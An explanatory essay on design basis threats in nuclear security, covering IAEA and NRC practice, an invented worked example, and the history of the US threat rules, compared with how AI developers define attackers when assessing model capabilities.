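# Design Basis Threats and Adversary Modeling in Nuclear Security and Counterterrorism as Precedents for AI Capability Assessment

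## What is a design basis threat, and why is it compared with testing AI models?

A design basis threat (DBT) is an official written description of the attackers that a nuclear site must defeat. It covers their number, training, weapons and aims, and whether they have inside help. Engineers design the site's defences against that description, and evaluators later use it to judge them. Companies that build the most capable AI models face a related task. Before releasing a model, they test whether it would help an attacker with tasks such as making a biological weapon or breaking into a computer network. The results mean little until the companies have defined that attacker.

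No site can withstand every conceivable attacker. An army could overrun any power station, and no electricity company could afford enough guards to stop one. A planner therefore has to choose an attacker stronger than a lone trespasser but weaker than an army, and accept that defences able to beat that attacker are sufficient.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian nuclear plants, had concluded that public safety required physical security at certain sites. But in the 1970s there was no credible threat to nuclear facilities that designers could work from, as the NRC's Robert Burnett (1988) explained in *Why a Design Basis Threat?* So the Commission described a hypothetical attacker, drawing on the historical record and on talks with specialists in terrorism, crime and physical security. According to Burnett, the Commission also wanted a consistent level of protection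 across power plants, and it chose the attacker's characteristics to produce that level when engineers designed against them. A DBT therefore reflects a decision about how much security to require as well as a judgement about possible attackers.

### What the description contains

The usual definition of a design basis threat (DBT) comes from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental body that publishes nuclear security guidance for states. The IAEA's *National Nuclear Security Threat Assessment, Design Basis Threats and Representative Threat Statements* (2021) defines a DBT as the attributes and characteristics of insiders and outside attackers who might try to remove nuclear material or sabotage a site. An insider is a person with authorised access who carries out or helps an attack. Operators use the DBT to design and evaluate the physical protection system,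 meaning the people, procedures and equipment that detect, delay and respond to an attack. The DBT mostly describes the attackers, and the operator has to work out how they might attack a particular building.

The American version shows how detailed a design basis threat can be. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 73.1 Purpose and scope*, a plant must prepare for a determined, violent assault by one or more groups, through one or more entry points. The attackers have military training and are willing to kill and to die. They may have help from an insider, who might only pass on information or might disable alarms and join the fighting. They carry automatic weapons and explosives and have land and water vehicles. The plant must also prepare for vehicle bombs by land and water, an internal threat and a cyber attack. The rule gives no numbers, such as how many attackers a plant must repel,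 because the specifics are classified, as the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities* notes.

The design basis threat (DBT) is weaker than the worst attacker that anyone can imagine. *Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Accident*, a National Academies study of what American plants could learn from the 2011 disaster in Japan, described it as the upper bound of what a plant's licensee must protect against. Federal, state and local agencies are responsible for anything stronger. The DBT therefore settles a question of liability and cost as well as a technical one, because the company pays for defence up to that limit and the public pays for the rest.

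### An idea from reactor safety

The term "design basis" was applied to accidents before it was applied to attackers. A design basis accident is a specified set of failures, such as equipment malfunctions, from which a plant's safety systems must allow the operators to recover. Thomas Wellock (2021), in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, traces the method to the early Cold War, when American reactor safety relied on such accidents, conservative design and several lines of defence. Engineers also wanted to know the probability of a major accident, but they could not produce an estimate that anybody trusted. One estimate in the 1960s was a major accident every 500 years of reactor operation. Another was so low that a reactor running since the age of the dinosaurs might have had only one accident. The regulatory staff judged such estimates useless. The Atomic Energy Commission, which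 regulated reactors before the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, treated working without probabilities as a strength. Its approach was to specify the accidents and have plants built to survive them.

F. R. Farmer, a British nuclear expert, thought in 1967 that regulation by design basis accidents was arbitrary, since somebody simply chose which accidents to count. General Electric, which sold reactors, argued at the time that the chosen events left out small mishaps that could grow into serious ones. A DBT's list of attackers can be arbitrary and incomplete in the same way. Reactor engineers have since partly addressed the problem for accidents with routine risk assessments that look outside the design basis. The National Academies committee that reviewed American practice found no equivalent process for attackers outside the DBT.

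### What the defences have to do

A nuclear site guards against two acts, theft and sabotage. In 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, brought together experts who named the same two as the worst outcomes. The Forum's *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026) defines theft as taking material in a form and quantity that someone could potentially use in a nuclear device. This is mainly what international rules class as Category I material: two kilograms or more of unirradiated plutonium or uranium-233, or five kilograms or more of uranium-235 in highly enriched form. The paper defines sabotage as damaging a facility and causing a massive release of radiation that severely harms people and the environment. A thief has to reach the material and get it out, perhaps in small amounts over months if the thief works there, while a saboteur only has to reach the right equipment.

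Against either, the defence must stop the intruders before they finish their task. Cameras, sensors and guards detect them; walls, locks and other barriers delay them; and an armed force responds. A barrier helps only after somebody has noticed the attack. At a hypothetical site, intruders need nine minutes to get from the outer fence to the end of their task, and the guards need six minutes to arrive. If a sensor on the fence raises the alarm, the guards have three minutes to spare. If the first alarm comes from an inner door, when the intruders have two minutes of work left, the guards arrive four minutes too late. Sites protect their computer systems in a similar way, by monitoring for intrusions and keeping critical controls off outside networks.

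Defence in depth is the principle of building several independent layers of protection, so that no single failure opens the way to the target. Making the layers independent is hard, because five copies of the same pump, for example, can all fail for the same reason. In the reactor debates that Wellock describes, General Electric proposed making the emergency cooling system so redundant that the plant could rely less on its containment building. Clifford Beck, an adviser on the regulatory side, replied that the company had missed the value of "independent lines of defense which differ in nature and in objective". Security layers can also fail together. The National Academies committee's main security lesson was that an extreme natural event can disrupt equipment, power and staffing at the same time, for days or weeks, and leave an opening for an attacker who did nothing to create it.

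The other principle is the graded approach, under which the targets with the worst potential consequences get the strongest protection. States also use it to decide which targets need a DBT. The IAEA advises them to consider one for the theft of Category I material and for sabotage that could cause high radiological consequences. Writing and using a DBT takes money and skilled staff at both the regulator and the site. For less dangerous material, such as some radioactive sources in use or storage, a state can write a representative threat statement, a less detailed description of attackers from which the regulator derives fixed rules for a whole class of sites. Operators of these sites follow the rules and may never see the threat information behind them.

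### Who does what

The state has overall responsibility and decides which agencies take part. These agencies, which include the intelligence services, the police and the nuclear regulator, assess the motives, intentions and capabilities of credible attackers. They derive the DBT from this threat assessment, and the regulator passes the DBT to the operators who need it. According to the IAEA's *Design Basis Threat (DBT)*, each operator then uses it to develop attack scenarios for its own facility and designs a system to meet the security objectives that the state has set in law.

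The US regulator, the NRC, has had DBTs in its rules since 1979. They apply to commercial power reactors and Category I fuel facilities. A licensee must defend against the assumed attackers "with high assurance", but the NRC does not dictate how many fences or guards that takes. Each licensee works out a defensive strategy for its own site, and the NRC reviews and approves the security plans. This arrangement only works because both sides assume the same attacker. Otherwise, a plant's managers and an inspector who disagreed about whether a defence was adequate would have no grounds to persuade each other.

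### Testing what an AI model lets people do

AI developers face the same difficulty with general-purpose models, which are programs that answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks on a computer. To judge how dangerous such a model is, a developer or an outside body runs capability evaluations, which test what the model can do or help people do.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* describes common methods that require very different amounts of resources. A developer can compare a new model with an older one it already judged safe enough to release. If the new model scores consistently lower on biology questions, it probably poses no greater biological risk. If the comparison is inconclusive, a bottleneck assessment may settle the question. Specialists identify a skill whose absence has held attackers back, such as laboratory technique, and testers check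 whether the model can supply it. The most demanding method is a threat simulation, in which people with little training attempt a simulated version of the core steps of an attack, some with the model and some without.

That last comparison measures uplift, which is how much more likely a person is to succeed at a task with an AI model's help than without it. Because a person can attempt a task for the first time only once, experimenters usually compare similar groups. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), an introduction from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, reports two contrasting results. In one study, non-experts with a model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. In a trial with 153 participants who did actual laboratory work,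 access to a model made no significant difference to whether they completed its several stages. The results show a gap between writing a procedure and performing it, though the trial used models from mid-2025 and its result may not hold for newer ones.

Developers define how much uplift is too much by setting capability thresholds, levels of AI capability at which they have said in advance that stronger safeguards are needed. Those safeguards can include restrictions on use, a halt to release, or tighter security for the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and allow anyone who has them to run it. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that studies the capabilities of AI models, compares twelve company policies, nine of which contain such thresholds.

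These thresholds resemble a DBT because they define a dangerous model partly by who it could help. OpenAI set its "High" level for biology and chemistry at a model that gives novices (people with a basic relevant technical background) meaningful help in creating known threats, beyond what the tools available in 2021 offered. An earlier version of Anthropic's policy set one threshold at significant help for people with something like an undergraduate science degree, and a higher one at substantial help for a moderately resourced state weapons programme.

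The CSIS introduction compares a harmful outcome to a gate at some height, and an attacker's existing money, skill, materials and access to a ladder that reaches part of the way up. A model adds rungs. It may explain how to enrich uranium, but it doesn't supply centrifuges, so an amateur stays far below the gate, while a state with a nuclear industry might gain the rung it lacked. The uplift a test finds therefore depends on who takes part. In an invented example, an expert succeeds at a task 90 times in 100 with or without the model, a complete beginner always fails, and a graduate student goes from 20 successes to 50 with the model's help. An evaluator who recruited only experts, or only beginners, would report no uplift and call the model safe.

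Guidance on AI evaluation therefore calls for defining the attacker early, much as the IAEA does. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) recommends that evaluators first identify the decision their test will inform, then the threat model (who might cause harm, and how), then the model capabilities this would require, and finally the threshold at which those capabilities become dangerous. Its running example is deciding whether to release a system that might enable software developers with no security training to attack critical infrastructure. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) likewise begins with threat actors and their motivations, derives thresholds from them, and designs the tests last.

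The assumed attacker serves a different purpose in the two fields, though. A nuclear regulator defines the strongest attacker that an operator must be able to defeat, and the operator strengthens the site until it meets that standard. An AI developer often looks for the least capable person whom a model could make dangerous, because more people could use a weapon if a model put it within a novice's reach. The developer also has no site to fortify, since millions of people use the same model for many different purposes. And AI developers usually write their own description of the attacker, whereas nuclear operators receive theirs from the state.

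AI developers are trying to write the equivalent of a DBT without the intelligence that a state uses to write its own. Much of what governments know about attackers and the weak points of nuclear security is sensitive or classified. The Frontier Model Forum reports that without this information, companies struggle to work out the paths to harm, design good tests and set meaningful thresholds.

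## How does a state turn intelligence about attackers into a written threat?

Engineers cannot design a fence directly from a government's intelligence about attackers, which might include an informer's account of a militia's weapons, a police file on a robbery and a rumour about missing explosives. The IAEA's 2021 guide sets out how officials can turn such material into a design basis threat (DBT). States are free to ignore the guide, and those that follow it have good reason to keep their finished DBTs secret, so the method is easiest to show with an invented case. Experts in an IAEA research project on security assessment also used one, trying their methods on Lone Pine, a hypothetical power plant in the hypothetical Republic of Lagassi.

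Arvenia is an invented country with one small research reactor that makes isotopes for hospitals. The reactor's store holds fresh, highly enriched fuel containing 12 kilograms of uranium-235. That is more than twice the Category I threshold, so Arvenia should consider a DBT.

### Gathering and weighing the evidence

Arvenia's officials begin with the threat assessment. They leave out any plan for attacking a particular building because the operator will work that out later.

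No single agency knows enough to write the assessment. The IAEA's *Development, Use and Maintenance of the Design Basis Threat* (2009), the predecessor of the 2021 guide, notes that intelligence officers may have little experience of nuclear sites and regulators may have little experience of assessing threats. Contributors therefore include intelligence services, police, armed forces, customs officers, Interpol, computer security centres and the companies that ship nuclear material. Operators report incidents at their own sites. Analysts also study attacks on other critical infrastructure, since a gang that has robbed a chemical works may be able to rob a reactor. Agencies like to protect their sources, so they may need written agreements on how to share information.

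The analysts then decide how far to believe each report. The IAEA tells them to consider the source's trustworthiness and technical expertise. An honest informer who knows nothing about explosives can mistake fireworks for detonators. Police and intelligence agencies should state their level of confidence in what they provide, and the analysts should take it into account in later decisions. While weighing the evidence, they often find a gap and have to collect more.

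Analysts should also count credible capabilities that no attacker has yet demonstrated. Intelligence is incomplete and attackers learn, so a site built only against known threats may fail against later ones. But the IAEA gives no test for telling a credible future capability from an imaginable one. Analysts have to argue from what a group already has, such as skills, suppliers and money, and reasonable people will disagree about which future capabilities those make credible.

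The 2021 guide lists twenty attributes to consider for each attacker, though analysts will rarely have evidence on all of them. Several concern the will to attack, which covers motives, persistence, and willingness to take risks or die. Others cover the attackers' goals, their numbers, and the weapons, explosives, tools and vehicles they can get. The list also includes planning ability, practical skills, knowledge of the target, funding and local sympathisers. Computer skills range from knowledge of industrial control systems to social engineering (tricking people into giving access). Analysts also consider whether the attackers could recruit, coerce or deceive insiders, and whether those insiders would be passive or active, violent or non-violent.

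Arvenia's analysts identify three groups:

- A separatist militia has raided police stations and an army depot. Its largest raid involved 12 fighters with automatic weapons and 20 kilograms of home-made explosives. It has little money, and a clerk at the depot gave it information. Two former army engineers have joined it, so the analysts credit it with the skill to blast through a reinforced wall, though it has never done so.
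- A smuggling ring of four people steals valuable metals. It carries no guns, has plenty of money, bribes employees and buys malicious software to alter delivery records.
- A protest group of thirty people climbs fences to get the reactor closed. Its members use hand tools and invite the press.

### Screening out attackers

Officials now draft the DBT in five tasks: they screen the attackers, collate their attributes, adjust the result for policy, tailor it to the site and finalise it.

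Screening starts with the targets. The state defines which consequences are unacceptable, and officials identify the targets where an attack could cause them. Arvenia's officials conclude that theft from the fuel store would have unacceptable consequences but that sabotage of so small a reactor would not. This rules out half of the possible attacks before the officials assess any attackers.

Officials then ask which groups have the capability to steal the fuel. The IAEA requires them to ignore existing defences when they judge this, so they cannot drop the smuggling ring just because it could not open the store's heavy vault door. If they did, the DBT would contain no attacker who made the door necessary. The operator could later remove the door to save money, and nobody would have planned for the ring. When defences are ignored, few groups lack the capability, and the IAEA expected in 2009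 that only the weakest attackers would be dropped at this point.

Officials next consider motive. The militia has never mentioned nuclear material, but the IAEA warns against excluding a highly capable group solely because it seems to lack a motive. Officials should ask whether the group's known motives fit with the consequences of an attack, and how good the evidence about those motives is. A militia that wants to govern a region might well want stolen uranium as a bargaining tool, and everything the analysts know about its plans comes from one informer, so officials do not exclude it. Its leaders could also change their intentions in a single meeting without anyone outside hearing of it, much faster than a group can acquire weapons and training.

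The officials exclude the protesters because stealing weapons-usable uranium, even with no vault door to stop them, would wreck their campaign, and because the police know the members and their aims well. The officials record these reasons, as the IAEA requires, so that a later team can reconsider if a violent faction breaks away.

### Describing an attacker who could exist

In the second task, officials sort the remaining groups into types and compile each type's attributes. They may label a type "terrorists" or "criminals" for convenience, but its attributes define it. Arvenia's team bases an armed type on the militia and an unarmed type on the smuggling ring.

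The IAEA asks for a combination of features that could realistically occur together in one attacker. It rejects combining the worst features of both groups as a precaution, which here would mean twelve gunmen with the ring's money, malicious software and bribed employees. The IAEA had pointed out in 2009 that some extremes exclude each other. The militia is poor and relies on speed and force, while the ring needs a theft to go unnoticed for months, and gunfire would end its business. A site that prepared for the two combined would pay for defences against an attacker who does not exist, which could leave less money for defences against real attackers.

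The other two rules, to ignore existing defences and to keep attackers who have no apparent motive, make the DBT more demanding, while this rule restrains it by requiring a credible combination. It doesn't settle the hard question of what to do when the militia could hire the ring. The IAEA takes this up later, when it asks the people who write attack scenarios to consider whether different adversaries might cooperate.

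### Adjusting for policy

The first two tasks rest mainly on evidence. In the third, officials openly change the result for policy reasons, some of which favour a stronger assumed attacker and others a weaker one. They may make the attacker stronger to allow for uncertain data or for threats that will grow. They may add a capability as a precaution, even if they have little or no intelligence about it. Public confidence or a neighbouring country's worries can also justify a stronger attacker.

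Cost is usually a reason to make the written threat weaker. Officials weigh what the site contributes to society against the harm from a successful attack and the cost of preventing it. They also compare the site's protection with that of other dangerous things, such as explosives, chemicals and biological agents. If attackers could do as much harm at a lightly guarded chemical plant, the next million spent on security might do more good there than at the reactor.

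Arvenia's team has only moderate confidence in its figure of 12 fighters and knows that the militia is recruiting, so it assumes 15. It raises the explosives from 20 to 30 kilograms for the same reason. It also considers a helicopter that the militia once stole and used to land men. The reactor would need more than its yearly budget to defend against a landing, and hospitals need the isotopes it produces. The government therefore gives that task to the air force and leaves air attack out of the DBT, but keeps the helicopter in the threat assessment. The IAEA drew the same distinction in 2009, saying that concern about cost should not lead officials to understate a threat but may affect whether the state or the operator counters it.

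The figure of 15 does not appear in the intelligence. Another team with the same file might have written 13 or 20, and the IAEA offers no formula for choosing between them. It lists the factors to consider and says whether each is likely to raise or lower the number.

### Tailoring and finalising

So far the description could apply to any site with similar material. In the fourth task, officials adapt it to this site's location, design, working practices and any local threats. They add an approach by water because the reactor stands beside a lake, and leave out rail because no railway runs nearby. An outside company is replacing the site's office computers, which gives the smuggling ring a way to tamper with equipment before it arrives.

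In the last task, the responsible authority asks the affected parties for comments. The operator objects that planning for 15 attackers will mean hiring more guards, while the police would prefer 18. After considering both comments, the authority keeps 15. It can do so because the IAEA leaves the final decision to the body the state has put in charge.

The IAEA's model DBT is a table with blanks, one column for an armed attacker and one for an unarmed attacker. Arvenia's version, with invented entries throughout, looks like this:

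| Attribute | Armed | Unarmed |
|---|---|---|
| **Action** | | |
| Theft | Yes, in a single raid | Yes, in small amounts over months |
| Sabotage | No | No |
| **Common attributes** | | |
| Number | 15 | 4 |
| Level of funding | Low | High |
| Insider support | Passive, non-violent | Active, non-violent |
| Tactics | Force | Stealth |
| Planning skills | Diversion; knowledge of the layout | Knowledge of the layout; blended attack |
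| **Physical attributes** | | |
| Willingness to kill | Yes | No |
| Willingness to die | No | No |
| Pathway | Road, water | Road |
| Type of weapons | Automatic weapons, side arms | Not applicable |
| Explosive | 30 kg, home-made | Not applicable |
| Tools | Power tools, hand tools | Hand tools, tools available on site |
| Technical skills | Explosive breaching | Operating facility equipment |
| Contributing insider | Person with access authorisation | Material handler |
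| **Cyber attributes** | | |
| Software tools | Standard software | Malware |
| Expertise | Social engineering | Social engineering; commercial tools; office systems |
| Hardware tools | Mobile phone | Computer, mobile phone |
| Ability to influence the supply chain | No | Yes |
| Persistence | Repeated attacks | Long-term |
| Contributing insider | None | Third-party vendor |

A blended attack combines a cyber attack with a physical one, for example when an intruder uses falsified electronic credentials to get in. The IAEA considers it very unlikely that anyone could remove nuclear material by cyber attack alone, but such an attack could disable the alarms or slow the guards.

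The table leaves out the attackers' motives and the analysts' confidence in each figure. Officials needed motive to decide which attackers to include, but a site's defenses have to work whatever the reason for the attack. Analysts worked hard to separate solid reports from doubtful ones, yet an operator who reads "15" and "30 kg" cannot tell which figure is better supported.

### Three ways to regulate

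How officials use the description depends on the style of regulation. Under a performance-based approach, as at American nuclear power plants, the operator designs its own defences against the DBT and the regulator approves them. This suits Arvenia's reactor because the designers can plan for the lake and the old building's unusual layout instead of paying for generic measures. But both the operator and the regulator must be able to turn a table of attributes into plausible attacks, or the operator will design poor defences and the regulator will approve them.

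Under a prescriptive approach, the regulator does this work itself. It writes a representative threat statement that isn't tailored to any one site, using a shorter version of the same process, usually with less rigour and perhaps fewer agencies. Suppose forty Arvenian hospitals hold radioactive sources. The regulator assumes three unarmed thieves with power tools, works out what would stop them, and orders every hospital to install the same locks and alarms. This spares each hospital the cost of a security analyst. But a hospital with an unusual layout could meet every rule and still have a gap, which its staff could not recognise because they are never told about the three thieves.

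Arvenia has in effect chosen a combined approach, with a DBT for the reactor and fixed rules for the hospitals. A state can also vary the approach by threat within one site. At the reactor, for example, it might prescribe measures against petty theft and set a performance standard for defending against an armed raid.

The seriousness of the consequences normally decides which method a state uses for a site. But the IAEA says a state should consider a DBT even for less dangerous material in three situations: when analysts know of a group that intends to attack, when they know of a highly capable group whose intentions are unclear, and when their evidence is too thin to trust. Although a DBT needs more information than a set of fixed rules, the reasoning in the third case appears to be that poor evidence calls for a more careful process and a wider margin. If a state needs that level of assurance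 but lacks the money or expertise, the IAEA advises it to obtain them.

### Keeping the description current

A DBT starts to go out of date as soon as officials issue it. The IAEA suggests reviewing it through the same process as the original assessment, for example every 12 to 18 months. Officials may conclude that nothing needs to change.

Some events should bring a review forward, such as an attack anywhere in the world, nuclear or not, that changes the perceived threat, a new law that changes who is responsible for the response, or a site starting to use more highly enriched material. An operator, a public authority or a technical support organisation can also propose a review.

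Suppose that, eight months after Arvenia issues its DBT, an armed group in a neighbouring country uses drones to drop explosives on an oil depot, and an informer reports that Arvenia's militia has bought similar drones. A full reassessment would take months. The IAEA therefore recommends a standing arrangement for passing threat information quickly between agencies and operators, and it suggests a set of elevated threat levels with extra measures agreed in advance. Arvenia's regulator moves from "normal" to "elevated". That day, the reactor's operator doubles patrols and stops deliveries to the fuel store, because the parties have already agreed what the new level requires.

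Meanwhile, the officials review their earlier decisions. They had left out air attack because a defence against helicopters cost too much, but cheap drones may require a different defence and division of work. If the militia has also grown and now raids with 14 fighters, the assumed 15 attackers are still enough to cover it, but most of the safety margin is gone. The officials can see this only if the first team recorded that it started from 12 and added three. In 2009 the IAEA expected the authority that develops a DBT to document its assumptions and decisions. The 2021 guide calls for a careful record of excluded attackers but does not ask for a similar record in its passage on policy adjustments, where officials have much of their discretion.

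A state can reduce the need for later changes to a new site by designing it to withstand a stronger attacker than the current assessment suggests. Thick walls, for example, cost less to build at the start than to add to a working plant.

### What the 2021 revision changed

The three rules about existing defences, motive and credible combinations date from the 2009 guide. The largest additions in 2021 concern computers. Only one of the fifteen attributes on the 2009 list was "cyber" skills. The current list treats computer skills in detail, and six of the 21 rows in the model table describe cyber attributes. Officials must also consider blended attacks and malicious software that arrives through a supplier.

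This guidance came late. The IAEA's higher-level recommendations on physical protection (INFCIRC/225) had included the DBT since 1999. According to Bunn, Holgate and colleagues in *IAEA Nuclear Security Recommendations (INFCIRC/225)*, the 2011 edition was the first to recommend protecting the digital systems used for security, safety and nuclear material. States then had to protect those systems in line with their DBT, but the guide to writing one hardly mentioned computers. In its *Document Preparation Profile (DPP)* (2016), the plan for revising the guide, the IAEA conceded that merely mentioning cyber skills did not give states enough guidance. The revised guide was due at the end of 2018 but appeared in May 2021.

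The same plan recorded two complaints that states had made at a workshop in 2014. They found "threat assessment" confusing, because the term could mean either the evaluation of threats or the alternative to a DBT. The 2021 guide changed the 2009 guide's name for this alternative from "alternative threat statement" to "representative threat statement". States also wanted more help with tailoring a DBT to a particular facility or transport route, and the 2021 guide made this a separate task. It replaced the three phases of 2009 with five tasks and added the model table, the suggested review interval and the preset threat levels.

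A few of the changes gave officials more latitude. In 2009 the IAEA advised them to use media reports and other open sources only if they judged them accurate and factual. In 2021 it said such sources "might be useful" if officials considered their accuracy carefully. Under the 2009 guide, officials could exclude a capable attacker if the attacker's motive was "completely inconsistent" with the consequences of the attack, whereas the 2021 guide tells them only to take consistency into account. The 2021 guide also drops the warning that cost should not lead officials to understate a threat. These changes don't require a state to assume a weaker attacker, but they leave fewer restrictions on an official who wants to.

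States generally see the recommendations as more authoritative than guides of this kind, and the recommendations appear in agreements between states and in some national regulations (Lackner, 2025, *Recommendations for the Ongoing Revision of IAEA NSS No. 13 (INFCIRC/225/Rev. 5)*). The 2011 edition is now being revised, and the subjects to update include emerging threats, insiders and computer security. The IAEA's *Document Preparation Profile (DPP)* (2024) calls for a limited revision, because states value stability in a text that their own laws cite, and sets a target publication date of the second quarter of 2029. A country that reviewed its DBT every 18 months would complete about twelve reviews between the two editions.

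## Who decides how strong the assumed attacker is?

Arvenia's officials had evidence of 12 fighters but assumed 15, and their government made the air force responsible for stopping helicopters. Intelligence informed both decisions but could not settle them. An analyst can report how many fighters a militia sends on its raids, but whoever has authority over a company has to decide how many of them it should have to repel with its own guards, at its own expense. In the United States, the commissioners who head the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) make that decision, within limits set by Congress.

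### Where the operator's duty ends

IAEA guidance gives the state the main responsibility for any attacker stronger than the one described in the DBT. The operator's guards would still fight such an attacker, and its engineers would still try to keep the reactor cool, but the police and the armed forces have to supply the extra force needed. This works only if they have accepted that job. If a regulator leaves an attack out of the DBT on the grounds that the military should handle it, but the military has no plan for that site, nobody has prepared to stop it.

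American regulators drew part of this line before they had a DBT. In 1967 the Atomic Energy Commission ruled that a plant does not need special protection against attacks by an "enemy of the United States", whether "a foreign government or other person". The issue arose at Turkey Point in Florida, where an objector wanted the plant's builders to plan for an attack from Cuba. The rule, 10 CFR 50.13, is still in force. According to the Congressional Research Service, the NRC holds that the rule mainly spares private owners from defending against attacks that typically only a foreign military could carry out.

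The rule's wording is broader than that explanation because it defines the attacker by allegiance, whereas the explanation, like a DBT, goes by capability. Al-Qaeda, which attacked the country in 2001, had no army, but it was an enemy of the United States and arguably an "other person". Taken literally, the rule might have excused plants from preparing for it. The NRC has not applied the rule that way. It meant its first DBT to be consistent with the rule, and it later strengthened the DBT against terrorists without changing the rule. Capability is also the only test that guards could use, since they cannot tell during an attack who sent the attackers.

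### How the American DBT grew

The DBT that the NRC adopted in 1979 described the attackers loosely, with phrases such as "several persons" and "small group". In February 1993, a man drove his car through a gate at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and into the turbine building. Less than three weeks later, terrorists set off a van bomb under the World Trade Center in New York. The driver at Three Mile Island had no bomb, but a van full of explosives could have entered the plant the same way. In 1994, the NRC added a vehicle bomb to the DBT.

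The attacks of September 2001 led to a much larger change. The NRC reviewed intelligence on likely attackers, consulted federal, state and local agencies and the industry, and on 29 April 2003 ordered plants to prepare for a stronger attacker. Plants had to add guards, patrols and barriers, check vehicles farther from the buildings, and screen employees more thoroughly. In announcing the order, the NRC called the new DBT the "largest reasonable threat" that a private guard force should be expected to face under existing law. That standard depends on a judgement about what companies can fairly be asked to do, as well as one about terrorists.

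In the Energy Policy Act of 2005, Congress told the NRC to revise the DBT by a formal rule and to consider twelve factors, including the events of September 2001, attacks by several coordinated teams, help from several employees, suicide attacks, threats by water and air, large explosives and long-lasting fires. The Act did not say how strong the attacker should be. In its final rule, *Design Basis Threat* (2007), the NRC stressed that Congress had ordered it to consider the factors and that it could leave one out after considering it. It wrote several of them into the rule, and added cyber attacks after members of the public asked it to, but left out attacks from the air.

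The rule's preamble also explains how officials arrived at the secret number of attackers. They analysed the size of terrorist groups in hundreds of attacks over several years, keeping the few very large attacks in the data, and looked for changes in the long-term trend. They then compared the results with the few known attacks on guarded facilities and with terrorist training manuals.

Even counting the attackers in a past attack required judgement. Several members of the public wanted plants to prepare for at least 19 attackers, the number of hijackers in September 2001. The NRC replied that one official report had counted four separate but coordinated hijackings, while the FBI had counted a single act by four teams. The largest attacking force was five men by the first count and 19 by the second.

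Even with better data, someone would still have had to choose how strong an attacker to assume. Suppose analysts had records of 200 attacks, of which 190 involved ten people or fewer, eight involved 11 to 20, and two involved 40. A site that can defeat ten attackers would be prepared for the group sizes in 95% of those attacks. Preparing for 20 would raise the figure to 99%, and covering every attack would require preparing for 40. Analysts couldn't tell from the records whether the last 1% is worth the cost of doubling the defence. To choose the attackers' tactics, rather than their number, the NRC's staff look at what potential attackers have used, discussed or trained for.

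Most of this happens out of public view. The NRC can change the secret documents that specify the attackers' weapons and other details without amending the published rule, as long as the new details fit the rule's wording. In 2007 it loosened some of that wording, for example by changing "up to and including" certain types of weapons to "including". There is good reason for the secrecy, since attackers who knew the assumed size of the group could bring more people. But as a result, the public can comment on published details, such as whether the attackers may arrive by boat, but not on how many attackers the NRC should assume.

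Staff check the threat more often than the Commission changes the rule. They send the commissioners a review of the intelligence every twelve months and must alert them at once if new information casts doubt on the DBT, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Threat Assessment*. The commissioners can reject their staff's advice. In January 2009, according to news reports cited by the Congressional Research Service, the staff proposed adding capabilities to the secret part of the DBT, and the proposal failed on a 2–2 vote. One seat on the Commission was vacant, and a fifth commissioner could have passed the proposal on the same intelligence.

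### The industry's part in the decision

The companies that pay for the guards also comment on the DBT. In 2006 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed how the NRC had set the 2003 DBT. It found that the process was generally logical and well defined, and that the number of attackers largely followed the recommendation of the NRC's threat specialists. But the staff had changed several of their other recommendations, including some about weapons, after the industry objected to them.

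NRC officials told the GAO that the changes came from further analysis of the intelligence, which outsiders can't check because the analysis is secret. The GAO criticized the NRC for having the same specialists assess the threat and collect the industry's objections, because this made it look as though they had settled on what companies considered reasonable to defend against. It did not claim that industry pressure had caused the changes, but it recommended that a different office gather the industry's comments and that the commissioners adopt explicit criteria for their decisions.

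Companies have a legitimate interest in what a defence costs, and the "largest reasonable threat" standard gives them grounds to argue about it. The timing of their input matters because, under the IAEA's method, officials first describe the attackers from the evidence and then adjust the description for policy. If threat specialists have already removed a weapon because the industry thinks it unreasonable, the commissioners may make the policy decision without ever learning that the evidence supported including it.

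### The dispute over aircraft

The most disputed omission from the 2007 rule was attack from the air. Al-Qaeda had considered a nuclear plant as a target for its 2001 attacks, according to an interview broadcast a year later. The designers of existing American plants had not analysed a deliberate crash by a fuel-laden airliner. In 2004 the Committee to Bridge the Gap, a campaign group, petitioned the NRC to make plants build "beamhenges", shields of steel beams and cables standing some distance from the important buildings. About 820 of the 919 public comments on the proposed rule supported such shields.

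The NRC's main argument was that stopping an aircraft takes weapons such as air defence missiles, which belong with the military. A plant's guards would have minutes to decide whether an approaching airliner was hostile and get permission to fire, and the wreckage could fall on a nearby town. The government had also tightened airport screening and reinforced cockpit doors. Plants would be responsible for limiting the damage from a crash. The NRC had told them in 2002 to prepare for large fires and explosions, and it ordered further measures in 2006.

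This is a strong argument against giving missiles to an electricity company, but it does not apply to a steel shield, which is not a weapon. The NRC rejected the shields because it considered the measures to limit damage sufficient. It cited engineering studies of a limited number of plants, which found that a crash was unlikely to both damage the reactor core and release enough radioactivity to affect public health. It has not released the studies, so critics could not check the calculations. Public Citizen, a consumer group, and others sued over the exclusion of air attacks, but the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit upheld the rule in 2009. The same court had ruled against the NRC in 2006 over a fuel store at Diablo Canyon in California, but that case was about whether environmental studies must consider terrorism.

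The NRC did require protection from aircraft for plants not yet built. A June 2009 rule requires designers of new reactors to show that if a large airliner hit the reactor, the core would stay cooled or the containment would stay intact, and the spent fuel would remain safe. Westinghouse had already proposed lining the concrete shield building of its AP1000 reactor with steel plates. The NRC treated the crash as a design requirement and kept it outside the DBT. The NRC can therefore still impose duties on operators for attacks beyond the DBT.

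### Different attackers for similar material

The Department of Energy (DOE) owns the American nuclear weapons laboratories and factories, so it both writes a DBT and pays to meet it. It adopted a stronger DBT in May 2003. In 2004 the GAO found that this version had taken almost two years to produce and in most cases assumed a smaller threat than the intelligence agencies had estimated. The department strengthened the DBT again in October 2004, revised it in 2005, and replaced it in 2008 with a policy called graded security protection.

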